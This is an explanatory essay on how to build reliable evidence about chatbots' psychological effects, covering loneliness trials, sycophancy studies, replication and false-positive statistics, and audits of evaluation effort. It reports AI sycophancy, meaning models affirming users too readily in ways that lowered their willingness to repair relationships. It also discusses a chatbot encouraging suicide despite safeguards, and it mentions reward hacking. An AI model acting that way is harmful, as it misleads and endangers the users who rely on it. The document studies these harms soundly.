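# Building a research field on AI's psychological and social effects: why the evidence needs many studies that replicate and criticise one another

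## The claim and the terms it uses

Research on the psychosocial effects of artificial intelligence (AI) asks how using AI changes a person's thinking, feelings, behaviour or relationships. Much of it concerns chatbots, both general assistants such as ChatGPT and companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI. The research is new and its results conflict. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) called the psychological consequences "hotly contested". Some researchers report better mood and less loneliness, while others warn of emotional dependence and less contact with people.

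The claim that chatbots make people lonelier, for example, appeared almost word for word in the headline of The Star's *Lonely?* (2026), a newspaper article about a year-long study of more than 2,000 adults in four Western countries. The study, *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Folk and Dunn, 2026), found that growing use of chatbots for company predicted growing loneliness, as measured by a single question about emotional isolation. Chatbot use had no significant effect on a broader and more stable measure of social connection. Folk and Dunn described the analyses as exploratory and urged caution. The Star passed on the caution, but also told readers that heavier users came to feel "less socially connected", which the study did not find.

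Other researchers have reached different answers. De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and colleagues (2026) found the effect stated in their title, *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a three-week trial, people who talked to a companion chatbot every day did not differ significantly in loneliness from people who played word games. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) took AI assistants away from ChatGPT users for two weeks and saw loneliness fall slightly.

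These results can all be true, because the researchers asked different questions. Anyone relying on the headline would need to know which chatbots it covers, who uses them, for what and for how long, and what the chatbot is being compared with. The Star describes an experiment in which new university students who texted a fellow student daily for two weeks became about 9 percent less lonely. Those who messaged a chatbot or wrote one sentence a day in a journal became about 2 percent less lonely. Whether the chatbot seems to help therefore depends on whether its users are compared with how lonely they were at the start, with the journal writers, or with the students who texted a person.

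Folk and Dunn also found that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. Lonely people would therefore be overrepresented among chatbot users even if chatbots had no effect on anyone.

### Validity as the property of a field

A 2026 essay by the Center for Humane Technology, a US nonprofit that earlier worked on the harms of social media, starts from the premise that no single study could answer all of this. Its central idea is that "scientific validity is never the property of a single study" but of a field, whose members build on one another's work, challenge one another's assumptions and settle on methods that have survived repetition and scrutiny. In the essay, the Center credits this idea to Ajeya Cotra of METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

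Cotra sets out a related view in an essay on her blog, Planned Obsolescence, though the essay is about AI risk in general and does not deal with psychology. She describes science as a social institution like the courts. Courts refuse to hear even informative rumours about a defendant, and scientists have similarly conservative rules about what counts as evidence. These rules make science slow, and Cotra worries that it may be too slow for AI. Svante Arrhenius estimated the warming effect of human carbon dioxide emissions in 1896, by her reckoning about eighty years before there was anything like a scientific consensus. In return for this slowness, society gets a stock of facts that people can accept whatever they believed beforehand.

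Suppose one reader gives a claim a 20 percent chance of being true and another gives it 80 percent. A study then finds a result that is twice as likely if the claim is true as if it is false. By Bayes' rule, each reader should double their odds, which raises their probabilities to 33 and 89 percent, so they still disagree. Six such studies would multiply the starting odds by 64 and bring the readers to 94 and 99.6 percent, but only if the studies don't share a flaw. Six studies that use the same poor question about loneliness might provide little more evidence than one.

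In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra defines consensus as "a set of facts the relevant scientists managed to agree about". Scientists reach this agreement by running solid experiments, arguing about how to frame a problem and noticing whose predictions come true. Because outsiders cannot easily verify a researcher's personal honesty, she thinks institutions do better to rely on specific norms, such as peer review and preregistration (a public, dated record of hypotheses and planned analyses, made before anyone sees the data).

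### Three ways to test a flattering chatbot

Researchers use the word "evaluation" for several activities that produce different kinds of evidence. Research on sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users or agree with them too readily, shows the differences.

A capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. For example, a researcher might ask a model for 18 minus 12 and check the answer. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) included a step of this kind. It counted a model as sycophantic only on questions the model answered correctly under a neutral prompt, because a wrong answer could otherwise come from a lack of knowledge rather than sycophancy.

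A psychosocial evaluation tests an AI for behaviour that researchers think helps or harms users. For example, a researcher tells a model that 18 minus 12 is 5 and records whether it agrees. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied the same tendency in personal advice. They gave 11 models thousands of questions and dilemmas and found that the models affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. Some of the dilemmas came from Reddit posts whose readers had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51 percent of these.

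An effects study measures people. Cheng and colleagues also ran experiments with 2,405 participants, 800 of whom discussed a real conflict from their own lives with either a sycophantic or a non-sycophantic model. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25 percent more in the right and were about 10 percent less willing to repair the relationship. Participants stated these intentions right after one conversation, so we don't know whether they apologised less in the following weeks.

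Few papers contain both a psychosocial evaluation and an effects study, though the link between the two is valuable. The sycophantic model in the live conversations endorsed users' actions about as often as leading commercial products, so the harm that Cheng and colleagues measured in people is relevant to the behaviour they measured in models. Without such a link, a sycophancy score is a proxy, an easier measurement that stands in for the outcome of interest. The Center for Humane Technology lists reliance on proxies among several measurement problems. Capability scores are even less direct. According to *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026), models with similar capability scores can behave differently enough to produce different outcomes for users. *Psychological Competence as a Missing Dimension in AI Evaluation* (2026) makes the same criticism of safety testing,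 where evaluators typically examine what a model says and not how its answers influence the reader.

### Kinds of study

One way to study people is a survey, which asks a sample of them questions, often just once. For example, The Star reports that a Common Sense Media survey found 72 percent of teenagers had tried an AI companion. Surveys show how common something is and what tends to occur with it, but a one-off survey cannot show which came first.

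A cohort study follows the same people over time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* reports that Folk and Dunn questioned their participants four times in a year. They could therefore see whether a rise in chatbot use came before a rise in loneliness. That order would suggest a cause but not prove it, because a breakup might lead to both. Folk and Dunn tracked breakups, house moves and other major events for this reason, but researchers can't adjust for factors they haven't measured.

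In a randomised trial, chance decides who gets which treatment, so the groups differ at the outset only by luck. Zhao and colleagues randomly assigned 625 American ChatGPT users to go without AI assistants for either one day or fourteen, and blocked 36 AI sites in their browsers. Loneliness fell further in the fourteen-day group, by a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely people's scores spread). But random assignment keeps the groups comparable only while people stay in the study. About 26 percent of the one-day group left before the final survey, against 14 percent of the fourteen-day group, so the people who remained in each group may no longer have been alike. The researchers got similar estimates after reweighting the data to allow for dropout, which is reassuring if the characteristics they measured explain who left.

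Chat-log analysis uses records of real conversations, so researchers don't have to rely on users' memories. In an analysis of 1.1 million ChatGPT conversations that Zhao and colleagues cite, relationships and personal reflection accounted for 1.9 percent of messages. This matters for the loneliness claim because it suggests that most people don't use ChatGPT for company. Logs alone contain no record of how a user felt the next day, so researchers often pair them with other data. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers analysed conversations from more than 1,000 Character.AI users and found lower well-being among users with few social ties who sought emotional support from companions. The headline of PhillyVoice's *AI chatbot companions could be making adults more lonely, new study finds* (2026)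 applied this finding to adults in general.

### What "valid" means

Methodologists divide validity into several kinds. Internal validity is how well a study supports the conclusion that what the researchers varied caused the difference they saw. The uneven dropout in the deactivation trial threatens its internal validity.

External validity is the degree to which the conclusion holds for other people, AI systems, places and times. Zhao and colleagues screened 7,900 people and invited the 1,250 who met their criteria, which included using Chrome as the main browser and being willing to give up AI for $40 a week. The trial therefore excluded anyone too attached to their chatbot to give it up for that amount. Those may be the users that worried readers have most in mind.

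A measure has construct validity to the extent that it captures what it is meant to capture, such as loneliness, which is called the construct. Feeling lonely differs from being alone, so Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use*, measured loneliness and time with others separately. They also measured emotional dependence and problematic use separately. The result can depend on the measure chosen. In a three-week trial by Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, people who talked to a sycophantic AI rated their satisfaction with real-world social contact at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 for people who talked to a neutral one. The two groups spent about the same time with others, so the researchers would have reported no effect if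 they had measured only time.

Terms for AI behaviour raise the same difficulty. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that researchers have used "sycophancy" for agreeing with false statements, supporting a user's politics and taking the user's side in a quarrel, so two papers on sycophancy may be about different behaviours.

These definitions limit the thesis. Internal validity is a property of a single study, so repeating a well-run trial does not make the original any sounder. But when the trial ends, outsiders don't yet have a good way to tell whether it was well run or whether its result would hold elsewhere. The Center for Humane Technology's sentence is easier to defend if it is about when a finding deserves trust than if it uses "validity" in the technical sense.

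### Repeating and checking

People often use "replication" loosely for any second look at a finding. The table separates four activities, using the deactivation trial as the example.

| Activity | What researchers do | Applied to the deactivation trial |
|---|---|---|
| Direct replication | Follow the original method as closely as possible with new participants | Recruit new ChatGPT users, block the same sites for two weeks, use the same loneliness scale |
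| Conceptual replication | Test the same claim with a different method, measure or AI system | Give AI to people who have never used it and see whether they become lonelier |
| Reanalysis | Analyse the existing data afresh | Make different assumptions about the people who dropped out |
| Criticism | Argue that the design or reasoning does not support the conclusion | Object that being paid to give up AI changes behaviour in its own right |

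A failed direct replication casts doubt on the original result, or suggests that it depended on the original sample or the time of the study. A failed conceptual replication is harder to interpret, because the new method may be at fault.

The sycophancy experiments include something close to both. The 2025 version of Cheng and colleagues' paper had two experiments, one with written scenarios and one with live conversations. The 2026 version added another scenario experiment with nearly the same procedure, which varied whether participants believed a person or an AI had written the reply. Participants' sense of being in the right rose by 62 percent in the original scenario experiment, 43 percent in the added one and 25 percent in the live conversations. The effect appeared each time, and it was smallest in the live conversations, the most lifelike setting. But the same team ran all three experiments,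 so any blind spot of theirs would affect all three.

Reanalysis can be shallow or deep. *Principles for Meta-Science and AI Safety Replications*, a guide for AI safety researchers, notes that reproducing a paper's figures should be trivial once its authors have released their code, and that getting the same numbers does not show that the effect is real. The guide recommends asking whether the claim survives a statistical test and holds for more than one family of models. Criticism, like reanalysis, needs no new participants. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) audits SycEval, a test of how readily models give way when a user objects. The audit reports two confounds, which are features that vary along with the thing being studied and so make it unclear what a score measures.

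### What makes a group of researchers a field

A research field needs shared questions, methods and data. Its members also need places to publish and meet, and a habit of checking one another's work. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous behaviour, has argued that most scientific and engineering fields mature by turning exploratory work into rigorous standards. It has also argued that evaluation results are unsuitable for high-stakes decisions until people have confidence in the process that produced them.

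Research on AI's psychosocial effects partly meets that standard. The Center for Humane Technology reports that most teams building psychosocial evaluations still start from scratch, with their own constructs, scoring rules and vocabulary, and have no shared access to good conversation data. The papers on loneliness are split between psychology and consumer research journals. But the researchers do read one another's work. Zhao and colleagues cite both Folk and Dunn and De Freitas and colleagues, and they withdrew AI from existing users partly because trials that introduce people to AI, like the one by Fang and colleagues, can only show what happens to newcomers.

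Independent checking is harder to find. Diyi Yang of Stanford co-authored both the deactivation trial and the three-week sycophancy trial, and the Character.AI study came from her lab. Myra Cheng and Cinoo Lee, who co-authored the 2026 sycophancy experiments, also worked on the three-week trial. Such overlap is normal in a young research area and doesn't count against the work. But agreement among these papers is weaker evidence than the same agreement among unconnected researchers would be, because colleagues tend to share measures and assumptions, and therefore mistakes.

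## Why a single study cannot settle what AI does to people

The argument against relying on one study has four premises. Chance produces some positive results where no effect exists. Researchers and journals report positive results more readily than null ones. An effect can exist for some people or some chatbots and be absent, or even reversed, for others. Some flaws recur each time researchers repeat a study. If these premises are right, one result, even an honest one, usually can't settle a claim such as "chatbots make people lonelier". The premises aren't equally strong, though, and a single study can deal with chance if it is large enough.

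### The false-positive calculation

Researchers conventionally call a result statistically significant if a result at least as extreme would occur less than 5 percent of the time when no effect exists. The probability that a significant finding is true depends on this threshold, on how plausible the claim was before the study, and on the study's statistical power, which is its chance of detecting an effect that exists. Readers often mistake the 5 percent threshold for a 95 percent chance that the finding is true.

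*Why Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Ioannidis, 2005) popularised a way to calculate how likely a statistically significant result is to reflect a real effect. Suppose researchers test 1,000 claims about how AI affects people, and 200 of them are true. At a 5 percent significance threshold, the 800 false claims produce 40 significant results by chance. If the studies have 20 percent power, the 200 true claims also produce 40, so a significant result has a 50 percent chance of reflecting a real effect. With 80 percent power, the true claims produce 160, and the chance rises to 80 percent (160 of 200 significant results).

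A significant result multiplies the prior odds that an effect is real by the study's power divided by the significance threshold. With a threshold of 0.05, this factor is 0.8/0.05 = 16 for a study with 80 percent power and 4 for one with 20 percent power. A second, independent significant result multiplies the odds by the same factor again. The table gives the chance that an effect is real, starting from odds of 1 to 4 and assuming that both studies have the same power.

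| Power of each study | After one significant result | After a second significant result | After a failed repeat instead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 50% | 80% | 46% |
| 80% | 80% | 98% | 46% |

Two weak studies that agree are worth about as much as one strong one. Weak studies are common in neighbouring fields. *Power failure* (Button, Ioannidis and colleagues) found very low average statistical power in neuroscience, and *The Certainty Bound* (Pollanen, 2026) uses a figure of 35 percent for psychology before its recent reforms.

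The odds of 1 to 4 are an assumption, and the answer depends heavily on it. *Reproducibility and Statistical Methodology* (Almudevar and Almudevar, 2026) suggests that about half of the treatments in randomised clinical trials work better than the alternative, but perhaps 5 percent of the hypotheses in exploratory research are true. With 80 percent power, a significant result would be 94 percent likely to be true in the clinical trials and 46 percent likely in the exploratory research. Research on AI's psychosocial effects includes both kinds of work. Some researchers test one outcome they named in advance, while others look through a dozen scales to see which ones changed.

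Recruiting more people raises a study's power, its chance of detecting a real effect, but power can't exceed 100 percent. At the usual 5 percent significance threshold, a significant result can therefore multiply the odds that a claim is true by 20 at most. Pollanen calculates that if those odds start at 1 to 4, one significant result cannot make the claim more than 83 percent likely, however many people take part. If only a tenth of the claims tested are true, the maximum is 69 percent.

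The ceiling applies to a reader who knows only that the result passed the 5 percent threshold. A p-value of 0.0001 is far stronger evidence than one of 0.049, but both count the same in the calculation. Goodman and Greenland (2007) objected that Ioannidis's model "severely diminishes the evidential value of studies". Ioannidis (2007) replied that he had never claimed that no study could be convincing, and that credibility in his own examples ranged from 0.1 to 85 percent depending on the design. Both sides accept that statistical significance alone is a poor guide to whether a claim is true.

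### What a failed repeat means

In both rows of the table, a failed replication leaves a 46 percent chance that the effect is real, so it does not refute the claim. For the strong studies, the chance falls from 80 percent, which should change a reader's mind. For the weak ones, it falls from only 50 percent, and the reader learns little, because a weak study usually fails even when the effect is real.

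Replications also often fail when nobody has done anything wrong. *This came up in class today and I wanted to repost it* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, gives the example of studies of a real effect that each have 80 percent power. Chance alone would spread 95 percent of their p-values between 0.0000016 and 0.42. If two teams ran such studies, there would be a 32 percent chance that exactly one got a significant result, which a journalist might well report as a dispute.

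In *How Replicable Are Statistically Significant Findings?*, Vu and Faridani (2026) used published research in experimental economics, psychology and social science to estimate how often significant results replicate. A result that just reaches significance, with a p-value of 0.05, has a 10 to 25 percent chance of doing so again in a repeat of the same size. A failed repeat doesn't show that the original finding was false, because most just-significant estimates overstate the effect, and a study with an ordinary sample often fails to detect the smaller true effect. In experimental economics, a successful repeat of such a result cuts the probability that the true effect is close to zero from 16 to 2 percent, while a failed repeat raises it only to 21 percent.

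When a replication is no larger than the original study, a success is much more informative than a failure. A team that wants a failed replication to be informative has to recruit many more people than the original team did.

### Why small studies exaggerate

The calculation so far has treated each claim as either true or false. But AI probably has at least a tiny effect on loneliness, so it is often better to ask how large the effect is. Small studies that reach statistical significance give biased estimates of that size.

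Researchers often express the size of an effect as d, the difference between two groups divided by the standard deviation of the outcome. Suppose the true effect of a chatbot on loneliness is d = 0.2, which is small by the usual convention. A trial with 63 people in each group would have 20 percent power to detect it, according to *Statistically significant results from low-power analyses* (Jaksic, Perneger and Combescure, 2026). At that size, the observed difference must reach about 0.35 to be significant, so any significant result in the right direction is at least 75 percent too large. With 394 people in each group, the power is 80 percent and the threshold drops to about 0.14, which is below the true effect, so an accurate estimate can be significant.

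Jaksic and colleagues simulated many such trials. When the true effect was d = 0.5, significant results averaged 2.12 times the true difference at 20 percent power and 1.13 times at 80 percent. At 20 percent power, more than half of the significant results in the right direction were over twice the true size.

*Enhancing Statistical Inference in Psychological Research via Prospective and Retrospective Design Analysis* calls it a fallacy to think that an effect must be strong if even a small study could detect it, because noise can push a result over the threshold for statistical significance as easily as a real effect can.

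The problem is relevant to chatbots because careful trials report small effects. In Zhao and colleagues' deactivation trial, for example, the difference was a tenth of a standard deviation. Detecting an effect of that size with 80 percent power by comparing only final scores would take about 1,570 people in each group, and the trial had 625 in all. Zhao and colleagues also measured loneliness beforehand, which makes the comparison more precise, so the real shortfall is smaller than that. Even so, the true effect could easily be smaller than their estimate.

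### Selective reporting

Small studies do more harm because researchers don't publish all their results. If they did, the overestimates and underestimates would roughly cancel. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences*, Tyner, Abatayo and colleagues (2026) collected 3,066 claims from 200 papers and found that about 90 percent had significant results. Studies with the modest power typical of these fields could not produce significant results that often, even if every hypothesis were true.

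Ioannidis's model includes a bias term, which is the share of analyses that should have come out null but that researchers present as findings anyway, for example by switching to a different outcome or leaving some participants out. If this share is one in ten, a significant result from a study with 80 percent power is 59 percent likely to be true, compared with 80 percent without bias. A significant result in a second such study raises the likelihood to 89 percent, compared with 98 percent without bias. Researchers can introduce this bias without being dishonest, for example by trying two reasonable loneliness scales and writing up the clearer result.

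Selection can also happen between teams. Suppose ten teams each test the same false claim. There is a 40 percent chance that at least one gets a significant result, and that team is the most likely to get press coverage. A reader who started with odds of 1 to 4 that the effect was real, and who learns only that at least one team got a significant result, should put the chance at 38 percent, even if every team had 80 percent power. Ioannidis concluded that findings from "hot" fields are less likely to be true, and the psychology of chatbots is now one of those fields.

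Having many researchers study the same question makes a claim more trustworthy only if readers can also count the studies that found nothing. *Most Published Research Findings Are False* (Moonesinghe, Khoury and Janssens, 2007) calculates how likely a claim is to be true if its prior odds are 1 to 10 and at least three of ten studies find a significant result. The probability is 90 percent if the studies have 80 percent power, and 74 percent if they have 20 percent power. The calculation assumes that all ten teams report their results, including those that found nothing.

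### Psychology's replication record

In 2011 the Open Science Collaboration, which grew to 270 contributing authors, began repeating studies from three psychology journals to test how often published findings replicate. Each team chose a study from a common pool, asked the original authors for their materials, had them review the replication plan and then preregistered it. *Estimating the reproducibility of psychological science* (Nosek, Aarts and colleagues, 2015) reports the results of the 100 completed replications.

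Significant results appeared in 97 percent of the original studies but only 36 percent of the replications. If all the original effects had been real and accurately estimated, replications of this size should have produced about 89 significant results, but they produced 35. The average effect, expressed as a correlation, was about 0.40 in the original studies and 0.20 in the replications.

Almudevar and Almudevar object to the figure of 89 because no field tests only true hypotheses. By their calculation, even sound studies would replicate only 44 percent of the time if 5 percent of the hypotheses were true. They also cite more favourable results from the first Many Labs project, which reported a rate of 85 percent, and from a replication of 18 economics experiments, which reported 61 percent. Pollanen similarly argues that low power, in a field where a tenth of the hypotheses are true, can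 explain a rate of 36 percent without any misconduct.

These are good reasons not to blame psychologists, but they don't make a single paper more reliable. Its reader faces the same risk of a false finding whether the cause is bad practice or bold hypotheses.

The largest test so far came out in April 2026 as part of SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined the credibility of social and behavioural science. DARPA, the US military's research agency, funded it. Tyner and colleagues tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published between 2009 and 2018. The typical replication had 545 participants, compared with 206 in the original, and a more than 99 percent chance of detecting an effect as large as the original one. About 49 percent of the papers replicated, and the median correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. Psychology's replication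 rate, also 49 percent, was similar to that of the other disciplines.

The replication rate depends on the definition of success. Tyner and colleagues applied thirteen definitions and got rates from 29 to 75 percent. The highest rate came from pooling each replication with the original study, which includes the original's exaggerated effect in the result. The drop in effect size depends less on the definition of success, and it is consistent with the simulations of small studies.

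The papers in SCORE predate today's chatbots. The Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) suggests that newer work may do better because many journals now require authors to share data and code. But studies of AI's psychosocial effects use much the same scales, samples and statistics as the psychology that SCORE tested. Until someone runs a similar project on them, a sensible starting guess is that a new finding has about a 50% chance of replicating.

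### Effects that differ between people and systems

Two studies can disagree without either being wrong. Suppose a companion chatbot lowers loneliness by 0.3 standard deviations in isolated people and raises it by 0.1 in everyone else. A trial in which a quarter of the participants are isolated will find no average effect. If half are isolated, it will find that loneliness falls by 0.1, and if a tenth are, that it rises by 0.06. Each average is correct for the people who took part, so recruiting more participants in the same proportions would make each estimate more precise without resolving the disagreement.

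Heterogeneity is the statistical term for variation in an effect between studies beyond what chance would produce. A single study gives no direct information about the size of this variation, but a modeller can borrow an estimate from fields where researchers have tested the same question many times.

In METR's 2025 trial of AI coding tools, open-source developers took 19 percent longer to complete tasks with AI. If trials of AI tools vary as much as medical trials do, the 95 percent range for the slowdown under METR's own conditions is 2 to 38 percent. For a new trial with other developers, tools and tasks, the range is far wider, from half as long with AI to 2.4 times as long. The chance that AI slows developers down on average across such settings is 77 percent. If trials vary as much as economics studies do, the range for a new trial is wider still, from 2.4 times faster to 2.8 times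 slower.

These ranges are rough. Nobody knows whether AI's effects vary as much as those of drugs, and if the modeller assumes almost nothing about the variation, the range widens to about eightfold in either direction. The width therefore comes mostly from the borrowed data. But readers who apply METR's 19 percent to all developers are assuming zero variation, which is the least plausible value. Readers who apply a result about one chatbot to "AI" make the same assumption.

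### Errors that repetition leaves in place

Repeating a study is a good way to check whether its result was due to chance, and repeating it in varied settings shows whether the effect differs between them. Neither helps with a mistake that all the studies share. Tyner and colleagues warn that an original study and its replication may have the same confounds or faulty measures, and so produce the same result, which both teams misinterpret.

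A short formula shows how much this can cost. Suppose each of k studies misses the truth by some error with variance s², and the errors of any two studies have correlation r. The variance of their average is the sum of k variances and k(k − 1) covariances, divided by k². This simplifies to

s² [(1 − r)/k + r]

If the studies' errors are independent, their correlation r is zero, and the variance of the average shrinks towards zero as studies accumulate. If r is 0.3, five studies leave 44 percent of the variance of a single study, and twenty leave 33.5 percent. An unlimited number leaves 30 percent, only slightly less than three independent studies would. Five studies with a correlation of 0.1 leave 28 percent, which is less than any number of studies with a correlation of 0.3.

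Larger samples don't lower this floor, because they reduce only the part of the error that comes from chance. What remains is mostly the shared part, so r goes up. In observational research, if lonely people are more likely to use chatbots and researchers can't fully adjust for this, a big enough survey will find a significant link whether or not chatbots affect anyone. Pollanen shows that a significant result in this situation eventually has no value as evidence.

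Researchers can make studies less likely to share the same errors by criticising them and using different methods. Suppose people who give up AI for a trial expect to feel better, and so report less loneliness. Every direct replication would repeat that error. A critic can point it out, and another team can then measure something less affected by expectation, such as how often participants call their friends. That measure has different flaws, so if both measures show an effect, it is less likely to be the result of a flaw in either one.

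Duede and Evans (2024) argue in *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* that scientists need common methods to understand and trust each other's work, yet the more methods they share, the less their agreement proves. They borrow the term "illusory robustness" for findings that hold up only because everyone tested them in the same way. The Center for Humane Technology complains that every team invents its own constructs and scoring rules, but if all the teams adopted one loneliness scale, their results would be easier to compare and any defect in the scale would affect all of them. A sensible compromise is for each team to include one common measure and at least one of its own.

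### What one trial or one death can settle

Two arguments that good evidence can stand alone are partly right. One is that a large, well-run trial can outweigh many small ones. The other is that a single well-documented death can reveal a danger that no average shows.

A large trial can rule out chance. Vu and Faridani estimate that a result in experimental economics needs a p-value below 0.00006 to have an 80 percent chance of replicating in a study of the same size. Few small studies of modest effects reach that threshold, but a trial with thousands of participants might. Large trials can also rule out big effects. With 3,000 people in each group, the margin of error is about 0.05 standard deviations. If such a trial estimated the effect of a month's chatbot use on loneliness at 0.02 standard deviations, it would refute the claim that this chatbot makes people like the participants much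 lonelier in a month.

That claim has to be narrow because the trial could not show what happens after a year, with a different model, or among people who would never sign up for a trial. It also could not show whether the questionnaire captures loneliness. Allowing for some bias, Ioannidis estimates that a well-run trial's positive finding has about an 85 percent chance of being true when the claim starts at even odds. This is high for one study, but about one such finding in seven would still be false.

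If a user dies by suicide and the chat logs contain messages encouraging it, the logs can show what the chatbot wrote and that its safeguards failed in this case. They are also enough, without further study, to disprove any assurance that the product never encourages suicide.

It is harder to establish whether the chatbot caused the death, because nobody can observe what the person would have done without it. Investigators can still build a strong case from details, such as the person dropping a plan to seek help after the chatbot argued against it. A court might reasonably conclude that the chatbot contributed.

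No single death can show whether chatbots raise or lower the number of suicides. Suppose 100 million people use a chatbot, and that without it 10 in every 100,000 of them, or 10,000 people, would die by suicide in a year. If the chatbot leads 200 people to suicide and dissuades 300 others, it prevents 100 deaths on balance. Yet investigators could document up to 200 deaths it caused, while the people it helped would leave no comparable record. Even a complete count of deaths might not reveal the reduction, since chance alone commonly moves a yearly total of 10,000 by about 100.

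## How research effort is divided between capabilities and effects on people

Studies of people are expensive to repeat and check, so claims about chatbots take longer to settle when little effort goes into these studies. Critics say that far more effort goes into testing what AI can do than into studying how it affects people. The Center for Humane Technology, for example, argues that the tools for evaluating psychosocial effects aren't good enough, while capability benchmarks (standardised tests that compare models) already change how companies build AI.

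Researchers could measure this imbalance by counting published evaluations, papers, staff or spending. Staff and spending would be the best measures of effort, because one trial can take more work than dozens of automated tests. But AI companies don't publish budgets or headcounts that separate capability testing from research on users, and many university researchers divide their time between several subjects. Researchers therefore have to rely on counts of evaluations and papers.

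### Audits of AI evaluations

In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind collected every safety evaluation of generative AI that they and their reviewers knew of by October 2023, and sorted them into three layers. According to Google DeepMind (2023), 85.6 percent were capability evaluations, which examine the AI system by itself, mainly its output. Another 9.1 percent were human interaction evaluations, which study the people who use the system, and 5.3 percent were systemic impact evaluations, which look at society, the economy or the environment.

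Much of the same team then searched more systematically. Rauh, Marchal and colleagues (2024), in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI*, classified more than 200 evaluations published between January 2018 and December 2023. According to *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025), fewer than 6 percent covered human interaction and fewer than 10 percent covered the broader context. These two categories have roughly swapped shares since the first audit, perhaps because the search changed or because someone mixed up the labels. Either way, about 85 percent of the evaluations covered only the AI system.

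In these audits, "capability" is a broad category that includes tests for toxic or biased output and would include a sycophancy test with no real users. The audits covered only safety, so they left out ordinary benchmarks of coding or mathematics. Adding those would bring the share that involves people or society well below 15 percent. But the audits probably missed some psychology research. Rauh and colleagues searched in English for the names of leading companies' models, a list that left out companion apps such as Replika, and psychologists who study loneliness may not call their studies evaluations.

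The largest recent audit, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), doesn't update these shares. It covered 186 reports that developers issued when they released a model, and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. The researchers scored how detailed the reporting was, from 0 to 3, on seven topics: bias, sensitive content, unequal performance, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the labour of data workers and content moderators. Developers averaged 0.77 and outsiders 2.64. The researchers excluded effects on people and society, such as changes in trust, because these depend on how people use a product, and a developer could therefore score 3 on every topic without studying users.

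The gap between developers and outsiders is also partly an artefact of how the sources were selected and scored. Reuel and colleagues found the outside sources by searching for evaluations of the seven topics, so those sources nearly always had something to score, whereas a developer's report got a zero for every topic it left out.

Capability tests that include people usually use them as a baseline for comparison with the model. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 benchmarks for models that interpret images, 49 of which report human scores. These people take the same test as the model, so their scores don't measure how using the model affects people.

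### Counts of papers

Paper counts look even more lopsided. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five leading AI companies and six American universities, published between January 2020 and March 2025. It divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, which gave the eleven organisations the equivalent of 5,105 papers. Only 22 of these, or 0.4 percent, dealt with behavioural topics, and none dealt with addiction or relationships with AI.

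The figure of 22 could be too high or too low. A paper counted as behavioural if its title or abstract contained words such as "sycophancy", "addictive", "persuasive" or "reward-hacking" (when a model exploits flaws in how its trainers score it). The list didn't include "loneliness", "companion" or "dependence", so a trial of companion chatbots might not have counted. The figure also includes papers on reward hacking, many of which have nothing to do with users.

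A broader definition gives a higher share. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems*, cite a finding that about 9 percent of papers at two major AI conferences between 2021 and 2023 involved human data. But "human data" could include a paper whose participants only rated a model's answers.

Even among researchers who work on AI ethics, few study psychosocial effects. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) sorted this literature by risk. Emotional dependency or one-sided attachment to AI appeared 17 times, and psychosis or suicidal thoughts appeared 5 times. People trusting AI too much or too little appeared 105 times, and AI systems encoding the wrong values appeared 195 times.

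These counts have different denominators, so they cannot be combined into a single ratio. In each, only a small part of AI research measures what happens to users. But none of them covers psychology and medicine well, and much of the research on users appears in those fields.

### Why capability tests are more common

A capability test needs a set of questions, a model and a way to mark the answers. Once a researcher has written the test, a computer can run it overnight on every new model. A study of effects on people needs ethics board approval, participants and often months of waiting. In *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) accept that this difference in time and effort is one reason why tests of AI without people dominate.

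The difference can be very large. By the earlier calculation, a trial needs about 3,140 people to detect an effect as small as the one in the deactivation trial. At that trial's rate of $40 a week, paying participants for two weeks without AI would alone cost about $250,000.

Capability results are also easier for outsiders to get and more useful to companies. Rauh and colleagues point out that anyone can test a model through its public interface, and that companies mainly publish capability results when they announce a new model. A record score helps promote the new model. Showing that users were no lonelier after a year would take a year, and by then the company would probably be selling a different model.

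Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said evaluations often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Sensitive content, such as hate speech, got the most consistent attention, and interviewees linked this to companies' fear for their reputations. Another interviewee said companies had stopped reporting environmental impacts because they didn't want to look bad.

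Developers used to report environmental impacts but largely stopped after 2023. They were clearly able to measure these impacts, which suggests that they stopped because they were unwilling to report them. The lack of published studies on psychosocial effects could be due to either unwillingness or difficulty, since these effects are hard to measure and a bad result would embarrass the company.

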